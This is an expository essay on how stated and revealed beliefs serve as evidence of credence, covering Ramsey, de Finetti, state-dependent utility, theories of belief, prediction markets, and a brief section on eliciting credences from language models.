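# Stated and revealed belief as evidence of what people and language models think

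## Why words and actions can point to different beliefs

We can find out how likely someone thinks something is by asking them or by watching what they do, but the two methods can give different answers. Suppose a woman says there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, but declines a bet in which she would win £10 if it rains and lose £10 if it stays dry. If she really thinks rain is 90% likely, she has turned down a bet worth £8 to her on average (0.9 × £10 − 0.1 × £10). Perhaps 90% was not quite what she thinks, or perhaps something other than her opinion about the weather led her to decline.

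Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence* and write it as a number from 0 to 1. The woman's *stated belief* is the credence she reports when asked, here 0.9. Her *revealed belief* is the credence an observer infers from her choices, given assumptions about what she wants. An observer who assumes that she cares only about money, and that every pound matters equally to her, would infer from the refusal that her credence in rain is at most 0.5.

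An observer needs a theory of choice to infer people's credences from their choices, and most work on this subject starts with expected utility theory. The theory predicts that people choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Utility is how much an outcome matters to the chooser, and it need not rise in proportion to money. For most people, the first million pounds would change far more than the second, which makes them *risk-averse*, meaning that they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff.

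An exercise in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how risk aversion can mislead an observer who infers beliefs from choices. Someone owns £1, has a credence of 0.5 in rain, and can pay £0.40 for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. The ticket is worth £0.50 on average. But suppose this person's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century. Buying the ticket then has an expected utility of 0.5 × log 1.6 + 0.5 × log 0.6, or about −0.02, while keeping the pound has a utility of log 1, or 0. So the person declines the ticket, and an observer who ignored risk aversion would put their credence at 0.4 or less.

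This probably doesn't explain the woman's refusal, though. On Bernoulli's formula, someone with a credence of 0.9 would accept an even bet for any stake up to about 99.8% of everything they own, and £10 is presumably far less than that. If she really is 90% confident, she must have some other reason to refuse. She may dislike gambling, or not want to take a friend's money. She may also suspect that the friend has seen a better forecast, in which case the offer itself has lowered her credence. Some theorists define a person's credence by the bets they would accept, which would mean that hers is not 0.9, but these other possible reasons for refusing are grounds to doubt that definition.

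### Ramsey's crossroads

An action results from a belief and a desire together, so it shows the belief only to an observer who knows the desire. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey used an example that doesn't involve betting to show how to measure a belief from an action. A traveller at a crossroads does not know the way, thinks one of the roads is probably right, and sets off along it. Someone who could give directions is some way off across the fields. Whether it is worth crossing the fields to ask depends on the trouble of the detour, how bad it would be to carry on along the wrong road, and how confident the traveller is. Ramsey proposed measuring that confidence by the longest detour the traveller would make.

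Say the wrong road would cost 60 minutes, and the traveller would spend up to 6 minutes on asking but no more. Write *p* for the traveller's credence that the chosen road is right. Walking on without asking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 60 minutes. Asking costs 6 minutes and removes the risk. At the longest detour the traveller would accept, the two costs are equal:

6 = (1 − *p*) × 60, so *p* = 1 − 6/60 = 0.9.

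A second observer watches the same traveller but thinks the wrong road would lose them only 30 minutes. This observer calculates a credence of 1 − 6/30 = 0.8. Both observers have seen the same act and calculated correctly. Watching the detour again would not settle their disagreement, because the behavior fixes only the product of the traveller's doubt and the delay from being wrong. A credence of 0.94 with a delay of 100 minutes would also fit.

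The calculation also assumes the traveller is sure that the stranger knows the way. If the traveller gives that only a 75% chance, and expects to learn nothing otherwise, asking saves only three quarters as much time on average, and the same 6-minute limit implies a credence of about 0.87. An observer therefore needs to know a second belief to infer the first. The observer also needs to know the longest detour the traveller would make, which is rarely observable. Suppose again that a mistake would waste 60 minutes and that the stranger is reliable. Seeing the traveller walk 4 minutes to ask shows only that the credence is no higher than about 0.93, and seeing the traveller pass by someone 10 minutes away shows only that it is at least about 0.83. Most real choices likewise give an observer only a bound on the credence.

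### Revealed belief and revealed preference

Economists have put far more work into inferring what people want from their choices than into inferring what they believe. Paul Samuelson began this work, known as *revealed preference* analysis, in 1938. The inference is fairly straightforward when people know what they are getting. When they don't, their choices depend on both their wants and their beliefs, and the observer knows neither. As the economist Charles Manski explained in *Measuring Expectations* (2004), researchers have usually assumed that people hold objectively correct probabilities ("rational expectations") and then inferred the wants. Someone looking for revealed belief does the reverse, assuming the wants and inferring the credence.

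Each assumption can be wrong. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) retells the case of Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who assumes that Sam knows what is on the spoon will conclude that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful, and will wrongly expect Sam to do it again. An observer who assumes that nobody likes eating wasabi this way will correctly conclude that Sam made a mistake, but would wrongly conclude the same about someone who does like it.

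Manski's own illustration is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists had taken this as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski imagined six types of proposer, who combine one of two wants with one of three beliefs about how the responder will react. With $10 to divide, the offers that maximize expected utility are these:

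| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Wants only their own money | Cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1/2 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an offer of half | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Rises from 0 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an offer of half | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Rises from 0 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an offer of everything | $5.00 | $6.67 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are entirely selfish. In the middle row, Manski has the proposer believe that the responder will accept an offer of *c* dollars with probability *c*/(10 − *c*), for offers up to $5. The proposer keeps 10 − *c* dollars if the responder accepts, so the expected payoff is *c* dollars, and a selfish proposer offers the full $5. A $5 offer is equally weak evidence of the proposer's beliefs. Even an observer who knew that the proposer was selfish could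 use it only to rule out the first row.

The assumptions an observer needs to infer a belief from a choice depend on the choice, and a good experiment can require very few. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe a person betting on the next flip of a fair coin. A correct bet on tails gives her a 45% chance of winning $1, and a correct bet on heads gives her a 55% chance. Betting on tails is the better choice for her only if 0.45 × *p* is greater than 0.55 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is her credence in tails, so *p* must be above 0.55. The observer has to assume that she prefers a larger chance of a dollar to a smaller one and that a dollar is worth the same to her however the coin lands. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because the only possible outcomes are a dollar and nothing.

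Suppose someone bets on tails after a coin has landed heads six times in a row. She could believe that tails is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy, or she could know the odds and simply enjoy betting against streaks. Köszegi and Rabin think the first explanation is much more plausible, and call the preferences in the second "wacky". An observer who accepts the first explanation can use her other choices to infer what she wants. If after six heads she asks for blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, she presumably likes blueberries more, since she thinks tails is more likely. This reasoning seems right for coins, which hardly anyone has feelings about, but less clearly right for elections, illnesses or wars, where people care a great deal about the outcome.

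### Why statements are hard to read

Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, wants researchers to ask people for probabilities and use the answers alongside their choices. Economics students used to learn that "a good economist believes what people do, not what they say", which Manski thinks was a mistake for the reason the ultimatum game illustrates. But there was some reason to distrust what people say, because making a statement is also an action, and the speaker may want something from it besides accuracy. For example, a builder may say there is a 90% chance of finishing by June mainly to get the contract.

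Sometimes a speaker wants to show support for a group. In *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, Schaffner and Luks (2017) reported a survey of 1,388 American adults taken in January 2017, just after Donald Trump's inauguration. Half of them saw two photographs, one of Trump's inauguration crowd and one of Barack Obama's visibly larger one, and had to say which was which. Among Trump voters, 41% got it wrong, compared with 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of nonvoters. That result is ambiguous, since people who had never seen the pictures had to guess. The other half only had to say which photograph had more people in it, and 15% of Trump voters picked the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters. The 2% and 3% give a rough idea of how many people answer any question carelessly. Most of the remaining gap of about 12 points is hard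 to explain unless some people used the question to show support for Trump.

Carelessness can be a much bigger problem than that. Online opt-in polls reward people for filling in questionnaires, which attracts what Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, calls "bogus respondents", who rush through without trying to answer truthfully. In a February 2022 experiment, Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. Such people are difficult to remove. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), a Pew study of three screening methods, found that one of them, matching respondents to voter records, increased the error because it threw out genuine respondents.

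Even a sincere and careful person may have no exact probability to report. Answers to probability questions cluster at multiples of five and ten, especially at 50, and some psychologists suspect that people who answer "50" often mean "I have no idea". Manski and a colleague asked 552 people for the percent chance that they would live to 75, and then whether they had meant the answer exactly. Just over half (288) said they had rounded or approximated. When asked what they had in mind, 248 of these gave a range, with an average width of 17.6 percentage points. The follow-up question invited ranges, so it may have caused some of this vagueness. Still, many of these people seem to have made up a single figure on the spot to summarize a less precise belief.

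Professionals' answers also depend on how a question is worded. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists for their single best prediction of growth and inflation, and also for the probabilities that each will fall within various ranges. Manski and two colleagues compared the answers and found that forecasters' single predictions tended to be more optimistic about the economy than their probabilities. Someone relying only on statements would have to decide which of the two to believe.

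Researchers often test stated probabilities for calibration and coherence. *Calibration* is how closely the probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about nine in ten of the days to which a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain. *Coherence* is agreement with the rules of probability. Someone who gives one candidate a 0.4 chance of winning an election and a rival 0.2 must, to be coherent, give a 0.6 chance that one of the two will win. These tests help assess the probabilities as forecasts, but they don't establish that the probabilities are the speaker's own credences, since a person could pass both tests by copying the weather service's probabilities while disbelieving all of them.

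### Language models

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to assign probabilities to the next piece of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It does nearly everything by producing text, so its statements are harder to distinguish from its actions than a person's are. The probabilities it writes out when asked are the most natural things to count as statements, though the probabilities it assigns to possible next words might also count. Its actions might include accepting a bet, voting in a game, or issuing a command while working as an agent, which means carrying out a task over many steps.

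Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, consider a mismatch much like the one between the woman's forecast and her refusal, in which a model gives an event a 60% chance but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If the model stands to win 2 points or lose 1, the bet is worth 0.8 points on average, and a risk-neutral chooser should take it at any credence above one third. Smolin and Wilder do not call the refusal irrational, since risk aversion could explain it, and they find such mismatches much less common in the most capable models they tested. But an observer has less evidence of what a model wants than of what a person wants. It is fairly safe to assume that a traveller would rather not lose an hour, but much less clear whether a model wants anything, or what it would want from points in a prompt.

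An action may also not follow from the belief and the desire at all. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small text maze. They analyzed each move in terms of the model's belief about its situation, its preferences among outcomes, and a decision mechanism that turns the two into a move. In three cases they chose as illustrations, the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked and moved that way anyway. Three selected cases can't show how often this happens, and because the reports came from separate queries, the correct answer may have played no part in the run that produced the move. But an observer who saw only the moves and assumed the model was trying to reach the goal would have inferred that it thought the way was open.

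## What theory says behavior can show about a credence

The simplest way to infer credence from behavior is to define credence as a willingness to bet, as the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti did in 1937. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, quotes de Finetti's claim that the terms on which someone would bet on an event reveal how probable they think it is. De Finetti imagined someone who has to name a rate *p* at which they would exchange a guaranteed sum *p* × *S* for a sum *S* paid only if the event happens. Their credence in the event is defined as *p*. For example, someone who thinks £7 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains has a credence of 0.7 in rain. De Finetti let *S* be negative as well as positive, so the person must be as willing to sell the ticket at that price as to buy it. This discourages them from naming a low price in the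 hope of a bargain.

Philosophers call this the *betting interpretation*. The person's *betting rate* is the price divided by the prize, which is 0.7 in the example. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, think the more plausible version concerns the bets a person is disposed to make, whether or not anyone offers them. If only actual bets counted, someone who had never bet on rain could have no opinion about it.

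The definition is attractive mainly because it lets an observer measure credence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to weighing. We assign numbers to masses by choosing one lump of iron as the standard kilogram and saying that anything that balances two copies of it has a mass of 2 kg. A bet works like the balance. At low prices a person would rather buy the ticket, at high prices they would rather sell it, and the price at which they are indifferent gives their credence. The definition also supplies an argument for coherence, since someone whose betting rates break the rules of probability would accept bets that together are certain to lose money.

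### Bets as a measuring instrument

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey held the weaker view that bets measure credences but do not define them. In *Subjective Probability* (2004), he gives the example of someone whose credence that there was once life on Mars is 1/10. This person should think $1 is the right price for a ticket that is worth $10 if there was. But Jeffrey doubts that even a winning ticket would really be worth $10, because its owner may die before anyone finds out the truth. If the person refused to pay anything for the ticket, an observer who defined credence by price would have to conclude that they were certain Mars had always been lifeless, or that they had no opinion. Jeffrey thinks tickets are a bad way to measure opinions about Mars. They work better for sports and lotteries, where results come quickly and betting is common.

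Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek criticized both views in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). In one of their cases, the owner of a sports team bets on the team out of loyalty. If the owner thinks the team has a 30% chance of winning but pays £60 for a ticket worth £100 if the team wins, the owner's betting rate is 0.6. The betting interpretation therefore assigns the owner a credence of 0.6 instead of 0.3. It also makes it contradictory to say that the owner is betting against their own better judgment, which is the natural description of the case.

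Another case is a puritan who thinks gambling is wrong and would refuse any bet at any price. The puritan has no betting rates and so, on de Finetti's definition, no credences. But the puritan still takes an umbrella out on cloudy mornings, which suggests they have some credence that it will rain. A defender of the definition could ask what the puritan would pay for a bet if they had no moral objection, but someone without the objection might also have different beliefs, perhaps about God. We would have to imagine a gambler with exactly the puritan's credences, which we couldn't do without already understanding what those credences were. Rabinowicz and Eriksson make this complaint about hypothetical bets in general.

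Eriksson and Hájek also argue that a credence should explain a bet. We would normally say that someone paid 70p for a £1 ticket because they were 70% confident of rain. If being 70% confident just is being disposed to pay 70p, this amounts to saying that they paid 70p because they were disposed to. That is not quite empty, since a disposition can explain an event, as when a glass breaks because it is fragile. But the same confidence would also explain why the person cancelled a picnic and brought in the washing, and a disposition to pay 70p for a ticket explains neither. Unlike the cases of the owner and the puritan, this objection applies even to people who always bet as their credences recommend.

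Jeffrey's weaker view survives these objections better. In 1956 he compared bets to thermometers, which are reliable only within a certain range. A mercury thermometer stops working at about −39 °C, when the mercury freezes, but colder things still have a temperature. Similarly, the loyal owner and the puritan could have credences that their bets don't measure. The view also lets credences explain bets, as temperature explains a thermometer's reading. But we know where a mercury thermometer fails because we have other thermometers and a theory of heat. To know which bets to trust, we likewise need some understanding of credence that doesn't come from bets.

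Eriksson and Hájek concluded that credence is a primitive concept, meaning that theories of belief and decision should use it without defining it in other terms. They thought that definitions based on preferences of any kind would also fail, and gave the example of an imagined Zen monk who has opinions about the world but prefers nothing to anything else. Bets can still be evidence of a credence if credence is primitive, but an observer who relies on a bet has to argue that it is good evidence in the case at hand.

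### When a bet changes what it measures

Offering someone a bet to measure their credence can change that credence. Ramsey compared this to measuring an electric field by putting a charge into it, which can disturb the field. Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this problem *interference*, and consider it more fundamental than the problem that some people dislike betting.

A bet can distort the measurement of a credence by changing how likely the event is. Suppose a woman is 90% confident that she will fall asleep by midnight, but knows that with money at stake she would lie awake trying, and her chance would drop to 50%. She should pay at most 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if she falls asleep by midnight. An observer who took her betting rate as her credence would conclude that she is only 50% confident of falling asleep by then, when she is 90% confident. A bet can also make the event more likely.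 Someone who bets on being happy next week might be cheered up by the thought of the winnings, though they might instead worry about losing. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an extreme case, in which someone who is confident that they will buy no bets today considers a bet that they will buy none. Buying the bet would guarantee that it loses, so it isn't worth even 10p.

Bets on a person's own actions cause a further problem, because the person can choose the action that wins. Someone might prefer to stay in tonight but be willing to go to the cinema for £5. They would turn down a bet that costs 40p and pays £1 if they go, because the profit would be only 60p. If the bet costs £40 and pays £100, they would buy it and go. The price is 40% of the prize both times, so there is no single betting rate from which to infer their credence. They would also sell the £100 bet for £40, stay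 in and keep the money. With large enough stakes, they would take either side at almost any rate.

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi accepted that people have no credences about actions they are currently deciding on. Rabinowicz and Eriksson object that the argument for this view would also rule out credences about any of a person's future actions, which people surely have. For example, someone can be 95% sure of going to work next Tuesday.

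An offer can also change the bettor's opinion, even if it has no effect on the event. Suppose a man's credence that a horse will win is 0.6. If a well-informed bookmaker offers to sell him a ticket that pays £1 if the horse wins, he suspects that the bookmaker knows something bad about the horse, and his credence falls to 0.5. If the bookmaker instead offers to buy the same ticket from him, his credence rises to 0.7. He would therefore pay up to 50p for the ticket but wouldn't sell it for less than 70p, and at prices in between he would do neither. An observer might mistake this gap for vagueness in his credence, although it was exactly 0.6 before the offer.

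Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb replied in 2006 that the man's betting rate does match his credence after the offer, which is the credence he acts on. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the point of offering bets was to find out what he thought beforehand. They also describe a bookmaker who asks him to agree to a price first, then announces who is buying and who is selling. This offer tells him nothing about the horse, so his credence stays at 0.6. But if he agrees to 60p and the bookmaker knows the result, the bookmaker will make him sell the ticket if the horse is going to win and buy it if the horse is going to lose. So he should refuse 60p, even though it still matches his credence.

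Rabinowicz and Eriksson therefore replace the simple rule, on which a person should accept a bet on *A* when the price divided by the prize is no higher than their credence in *A*. Their corrected condition is roughly:

price ÷ prize ≤ P(*A* would be true if I made the bet | I have the opportunity to make it)

The vertical bar means "given that". The part after it allows for anything the person would learn from having the opportunity to bet, and the part before it allows for any effect the bet would have on the event. The right-hand side is 0.5 for the sleeper because of the effect of betting, and 0.5 for the man offered a ticket by the bookmaker because of what the offer suggests. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (2013), the longer version of their argument, says the right-hand side is sure to equal the person's ordinary credence in *A* if the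 bet has no expected effect on *A* and the opportunity to bet is no evidence about *A*.

The corrected condition leaves out what people might learn from their own decision to bet. Someone confident that they are not a gambler gets some evidence against this by betting on it. People who follow *evidential decision theory* take such evidence into account when they choose, while those who follow *causal decision theory* consider only what their choice would bring about. One bet doesn't turn anyone into a gambler, so a confident person who follows causal decision theory would take it. The corrected condition follows causal decision theory. To infer a credence from this bet, an observer would have to know which theory the bettor follows.

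Interference is a bigger problem for Jeffrey's thermometer than loyalty or puritanism, because an offer of a bet on any subject might carry information, so no range of subjects is always safe. One possible defense is that people do have dispositions to bet at their credences, but lose them whenever someone offers a bet. Philosophers compare this to a live wire with a circuit breaker that cuts the current as soon as anything touches the wire. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find the defense attractive, but doubt that a disposition exists if the thing that should trigger it regularly removes it. In practice, the problem is often manageable, since neither kind of interference should matter much if a random draw picks the bet and the bettor can't control the event.

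### Why choices fix only a product

Another of Bradley and Leitgeb's cases shows a problem that would remain even without interference. Someone knows that they will be offered a bet on heads whichever way a fair coin lands, and that if it lands heads, all the money in the bet, including their own, will be counterfeit. The offer leaves their credence in heads at 0.5, but they shouldn't pay anything for the bet because they could lose real money and win only counterfeit money.

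This is an extreme case of *state-dependent utility*, which means that a prize is worth more to someone if one thing happens than if another does. Milder cases are common. Suppose a woman would pay at most 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if there is a war. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in war and peace will put her credence in war at 0.2. But perhaps she expects shortages and high prices, so that a dollar would be worth only half as much to her in a war. If she buys the ticket for 20 cents and war comes, she gains 80 cents at half value. If peace continues, she loses 20 cents at full value. She pays the most she is willing to pay when these balance. Writing *p* for her credence in war:

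*p* × 0.8 × 0.5 = (1 − *p*) × 0.2, so *p* = 1/3.

The same price fits many other credences, depending on what money would be worth to her:

| Value of a dollar in war, compared with peace | Credence in war, if she pays at most 20 cents |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 0.11 |
| The same | 0.20 |
| Half as much | 0.33 |
| A quarter as much | 0.50 |
| A sixteenth as much | 0.80 |

Offering her more bets wouldn't help. Suppose she is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar if there is war and one that pays 25 cents if there is peace. If her credence in war is 0.2 and money is worth the same to her in both cases, the tickets are worth 0.2 × 1 and 0.8 × 0.25, which are equal. If her credence in war is 1/3 and money is worth half as much to her in war, they are worth 1/3 × 1 × 0.5 and 2/3 × 0.25, which are also equal. Her choices reveal how much weight she gives a dollar in war compared with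 a dollar in peace. Each weight is her credence multiplied by the value of the money, and her choices don't reveal the two factors separately.

Baccelli gives the general proof. Write *p*(*s*) for the probability of each outcome *s*, and *u* for the utility of what the person would get in it. Take any other set of probabilities *q*(*s*), as long as none of the probabilities in either set is zero. Now multiply the utilities in each outcome by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). Since

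*q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] × *u* = *p*(*s*) × *u*,

every option keeps exactly the same expected utility. The two descriptions of the person predict the same choice in every possible situation of this kind, so no amount of watching could decide between them.

This was surprising because the American statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have proved the opposite. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he listed conditions on a person's choices and showed that anyone who meets them chooses as if maximizing expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that each prize has the same utility whatever happens. Savage's conditions rule out some kinds of state-dependence, such as liking umbrellas more than sunhats in the rain and less in the sun, but not the woman's kind, since she prefers more dollars to fewer in both war and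 peace. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls the assumption of constant utility a "convention" with no consequences for choice.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used currencies in 1990 to show how arbitrary this convention can be. In a simple version of their argument, a dollar will buy one franc if there is war and two francs if there is peace. A man is indifferent between receiving a dollar if there is war and receiving a dollar if there is peace. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him in war and peace infers that his credence in war is 1/2. A second observer, who counts in francs, sees him as indifferent between one franc in war and two in peace. If she assumes that a franc is worth the same to him in both cases, she infers a credence of 2/3. At least one observer's assumption must be wrong, because the exchange rate differs between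 war and peace, but the man's bets don't show which.

Ramsey tried to start measurement from what he called an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself. If someone is indifferent between winning £10 if such a proposition is true and winning £10 if it is false, their credence in it should be 1/2. But someone with a credence of 1/3 who values money twice as much if the proposition is true would also be indifferent. So the observer must already know that the proposition is neutral to infer a credence of 1/2 from the indifference.

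There are two main ways out. One, which the economist Jacques Drèze proposed, is to look at events that the person can influence. Imagine that the woman with the war ticket is a diplomat, who could hold peace talks. Her choices among combinations of talks and tickets show that holding talks would halve the value to her of a dollar in war, and would make a dollar in peace worth 1.25 times as much. If talks don't affect what money can do for her in war or peace, these changes must come from her credences. Talks would cut her credence in war from *p* to *p*/2, and raise her credence in peace from 1 − *p* to 1.25 × (1 − *p*). The new credences must add up to 1:

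*p*/2 + 1.25 × (1 − *p*) = 1, so *p* = 1/3.

It is odd that this works, since a person's power over an event also makes simple bets on it unreliable. It doesn't work for the many events that people can't influence, such as earthquakes or, for most people, wars. Baccelli argues that an observer can sometimes identify beliefs without such influence, if people choose in certain ways that depart from expected utility. Baccelli thinks this makes the problem more complicated for people who hope to read beliefs from choices, but no less embarrassing.

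The other solution is to ask people how likely they think something is. Karni and David Schmeidler have proposed using what people say as additional data, and the decision theorist Robert Nau holds that true probabilities can come only from "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Asking has its own problems, but it avoids this one, because the woman can say she thinks war is 33% likely without anyone needing to know what a dollar would be worth to her.

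### What a belief might be instead

Rabinowicz and Eriksson suggest that a belief is an inner state with two functions, tracking the truth and guiding behavior. The betting interpretation covers only the second, and leaves out some of the ways beliefs affect behavior. For example, a high credence in passing a driving test can calm someone and so help them drive well, even though they don't choose to drive well because of it. If beliefs have both functions, an observer can learn about them from how a person responds to evidence as well as from what the person does.

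In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses people whose actions conflict with what they say. One is a driver who learns that a bridge on the way to work has closed but keeps driving toward it out of habit. If asked, the driver would say the bridge is closed, which suggests a credence close to 1 that it is, while the route suggests a credence close to 0. The driver doesn't want to waste time at a barrier, so an unusual desire doesn't explain the difference.

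Several philosophers would settle such cases by looking at everything the driver says and does. According to *interpretationism*, people believe what the best overall interpretation of their words and actions attributes to them. Donald Davidson emphasized that words need interpreting too. If a companion watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl" (both are two-masted sailing boats), they may have misjudged the boat or may use "yawl" to mean a ketch. Davidson thought an interpreter has to work out what people mean, believe and want together, assuming that they are mostly reasonable and right. So when someone's words and actions conflict, the observer may have misunderstood the words, though this is unlikely for the driver, who speaks plain English about a bridge.

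David Lewis asked what an interpreter could work out about a person's beliefs and desires from a complete physical description of that person. He held that the interpreter should assign beliefs and desires that fit the person's behavior and that someone with the same past evidence could reasonably have. This offers a way to choose between descriptions that fit the same bets. If the woman with the war ticket has read that war would ruin the currency, and has seen good forecasts that put the chance of war at about a third, then a credence of 1/3 is a better interpretation than 0.2. Lewis's test also supports the driver's statement, because the driver has read that the bridge is closed and has no evidence that it is open.

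Daniel Dennett was more willing to say that there may be no answer. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to be something whose behavior others can reliably predict by treating it as rational and asking what it believes and wants. In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), he imagined a case where this method fails. A boy selling lemonade for 12 cents a glass takes a quarter and gives back 11 cents instead of 13. There may be no precise belief about numbers or coins that makes sense of his mistake. Similarly, an observer might be able to predict that the driver will turn toward the bridge on Monday and talk about the closure at lunch, even if no single credence explains both.

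Schwitzgebel also thinks that some questions about what a person believes have no yes-or-no answer. To believe something, on his account, is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of someone who believes it, and people can have some of these dispositions without the others. His best-known example is Juliet, a professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent. But she is surprised when Black students say something clever, and expects less of them before they have spoken. Schwitzgebel thinks it is more accurate to describe what she is disposed to do in different situations than to say simply that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. A credence of, say, 0.6 would be a bad compromise between her words and her reactions, because someone with a steady credence of 0.6 would sound unsure when asked, and Juliet doesn't.

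Tamar Szabó Gendler would say that Juliet does believe in equality, and that her reactions come from something else. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), Gendler used the name *alief* for an automatic, habitual tendency to feel and act in certain ways in response to how things seem. Her main example is a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors who step onto it believe that it will hold them, but many tremble and want to get off. On Gendler's account, their fear is poor evidence of their credence that the glass is safe. What they say and their decision to walk out onto it are better evidence. More engineering reports would do little to stop the trembling. An observer can therefore test for an alief by giving the person more evidence, since a belief should change in response and an alief may not.

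This distinction is useful for sudden reactions, but if every embarrassing action is attributed to an alief, nobody's behavior can ever show that they don't believe what they say. Schwitzgebel objects to giving conscious judgment this much authority, and he seems to be right about Juliet. If her low expectations affect her grading and hiring decisions for years, her case is not much like that of a visitor whose legs shake for five minutes.

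In *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014), Neil Van Leeuwen argued that many religious statements express an attitude he calls "religious credence" rather than ordinary factual belief. He doesn't mean a credence in the sense of a number from 0 to 1. He argued that factual beliefs guide people in every setting and change when the evidence does, while religious credences mainly guide behavior in settings such as worship, respond less to evidence, and help to mark who belongs to a group. Some of his evidence comes from a study in Madagascar by the anthropologist Rita Astuti and the psychologist Paul Harris. Adults in the study were more likely to say that a dead man's mind still worked in some ways if the story they had just heard mentioned his tomb and the rituals there.

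If a man says in church that prayer heals the sick, but takes his child to hospital as quickly as anyone else, Van Leeuwen would not have to call him a liar or a hypocrite. On his view, the hospital trip expresses the man's factual beliefs, and the statement expresses a different attitude, religious credence. To tell which attitude he has, an observer should check whether he relies on the claim outside church, when he would lose something by being wrong. But if he doesn't, that doesn't prove the attitude is religious credence. Neil Levy replied in 2017 that ordinary factual beliefs also guide people in some settings and not in others, and the driver heading for the closed bridge is an example. The man may also believe that prayer and medicine both help, in which case the hospital trip doesn't conflict with what he said.

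## What bets and prediction markets show

If someone accepts a bet at a known price, an observer learns only a bound on their credence, but the size of the stake can give a specific figure for it. Suppose tickets that pay £1 if it rains cost £0.25 each, and a woman with £3,000 spends £1,000 on them. If she thought rain was more than 25% likely and cared only about her average winnings, she would have spent all £3,000. She presumably stopped at a third because she didn't want to risk more, and how much a cautious person will risk depends on how likely they think they are to win.

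The calculation is simplest if her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. Write *p* for her credence in rain, *q* for the price of a ticket and *f* for the fraction of her wealth that she stakes. Each pound buys 1/*q* tickets, so rain would multiply her wealth by 1 − *f* + *f*/*q*, and a dry day would multiply it by 1 − *f*. She does best by choosing the *f* that maximizes

*p* × log(1 − *f* + *f*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *f*).

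Setting the derivative to zero gives

*f* = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), so *p* = *q* + *f* × (1 − *q*).

Gamblers call this rule the Kelly criterion. If a bettor stakes a third of her wealth at a price of 0.25, the rule gives her credence as 0.25 + 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.5.

An observer who assumed another utility function would get another answer. The economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, list the best stakes for several. One common family has a single parameter for risk aversion, γ (gamma), which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious people. The woman will have £6,000 if it rains and £2,000 if it doesn't, three times as much in one case as in the other. For this family, her stake is the best one only if *p*/(1 − *p*) = 1/3 × 3^γ, which gives these credences:

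| Risk aversion (γ) | Credence in rain, if she stakes a third at 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.99 |

The observer also has to know how much she owns. If she has another £27,000 in the bank, she has staked only a thirtieth of her wealth, and her credence is 0.275, assuming logarithmic utility.

How much someone bets on an event also depends on whether the event would affect the rest of the bettor's wealth. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), a blog post about challenging economists to bet on their theories, warns against judging a bet apart from everything else the bettor owns. Suppose a hotel owner has £100,000, but a wet summer would cut this to £60,000. A ticket that pays £1 if the summer is wet costs £0.25, and the owner thinks the chance of a wet summer is exactly 25%. Any risk-averse person in this position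 would buy 40,000 tickets for £10,000, because that leaves them with £90,000 whatever the weather. An observer who assumed logarithmic utility and didn't know about the hotel would put the owner's credence at 32.5%.

### From a price to the traders' beliefs

A *prediction market* is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The two largest are Kalshi, which has a license from the US government, and Polymarket, which settles its trades on a blockchain. News reports often present a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance. Manski concluded that such a price may show little about what traders believe.

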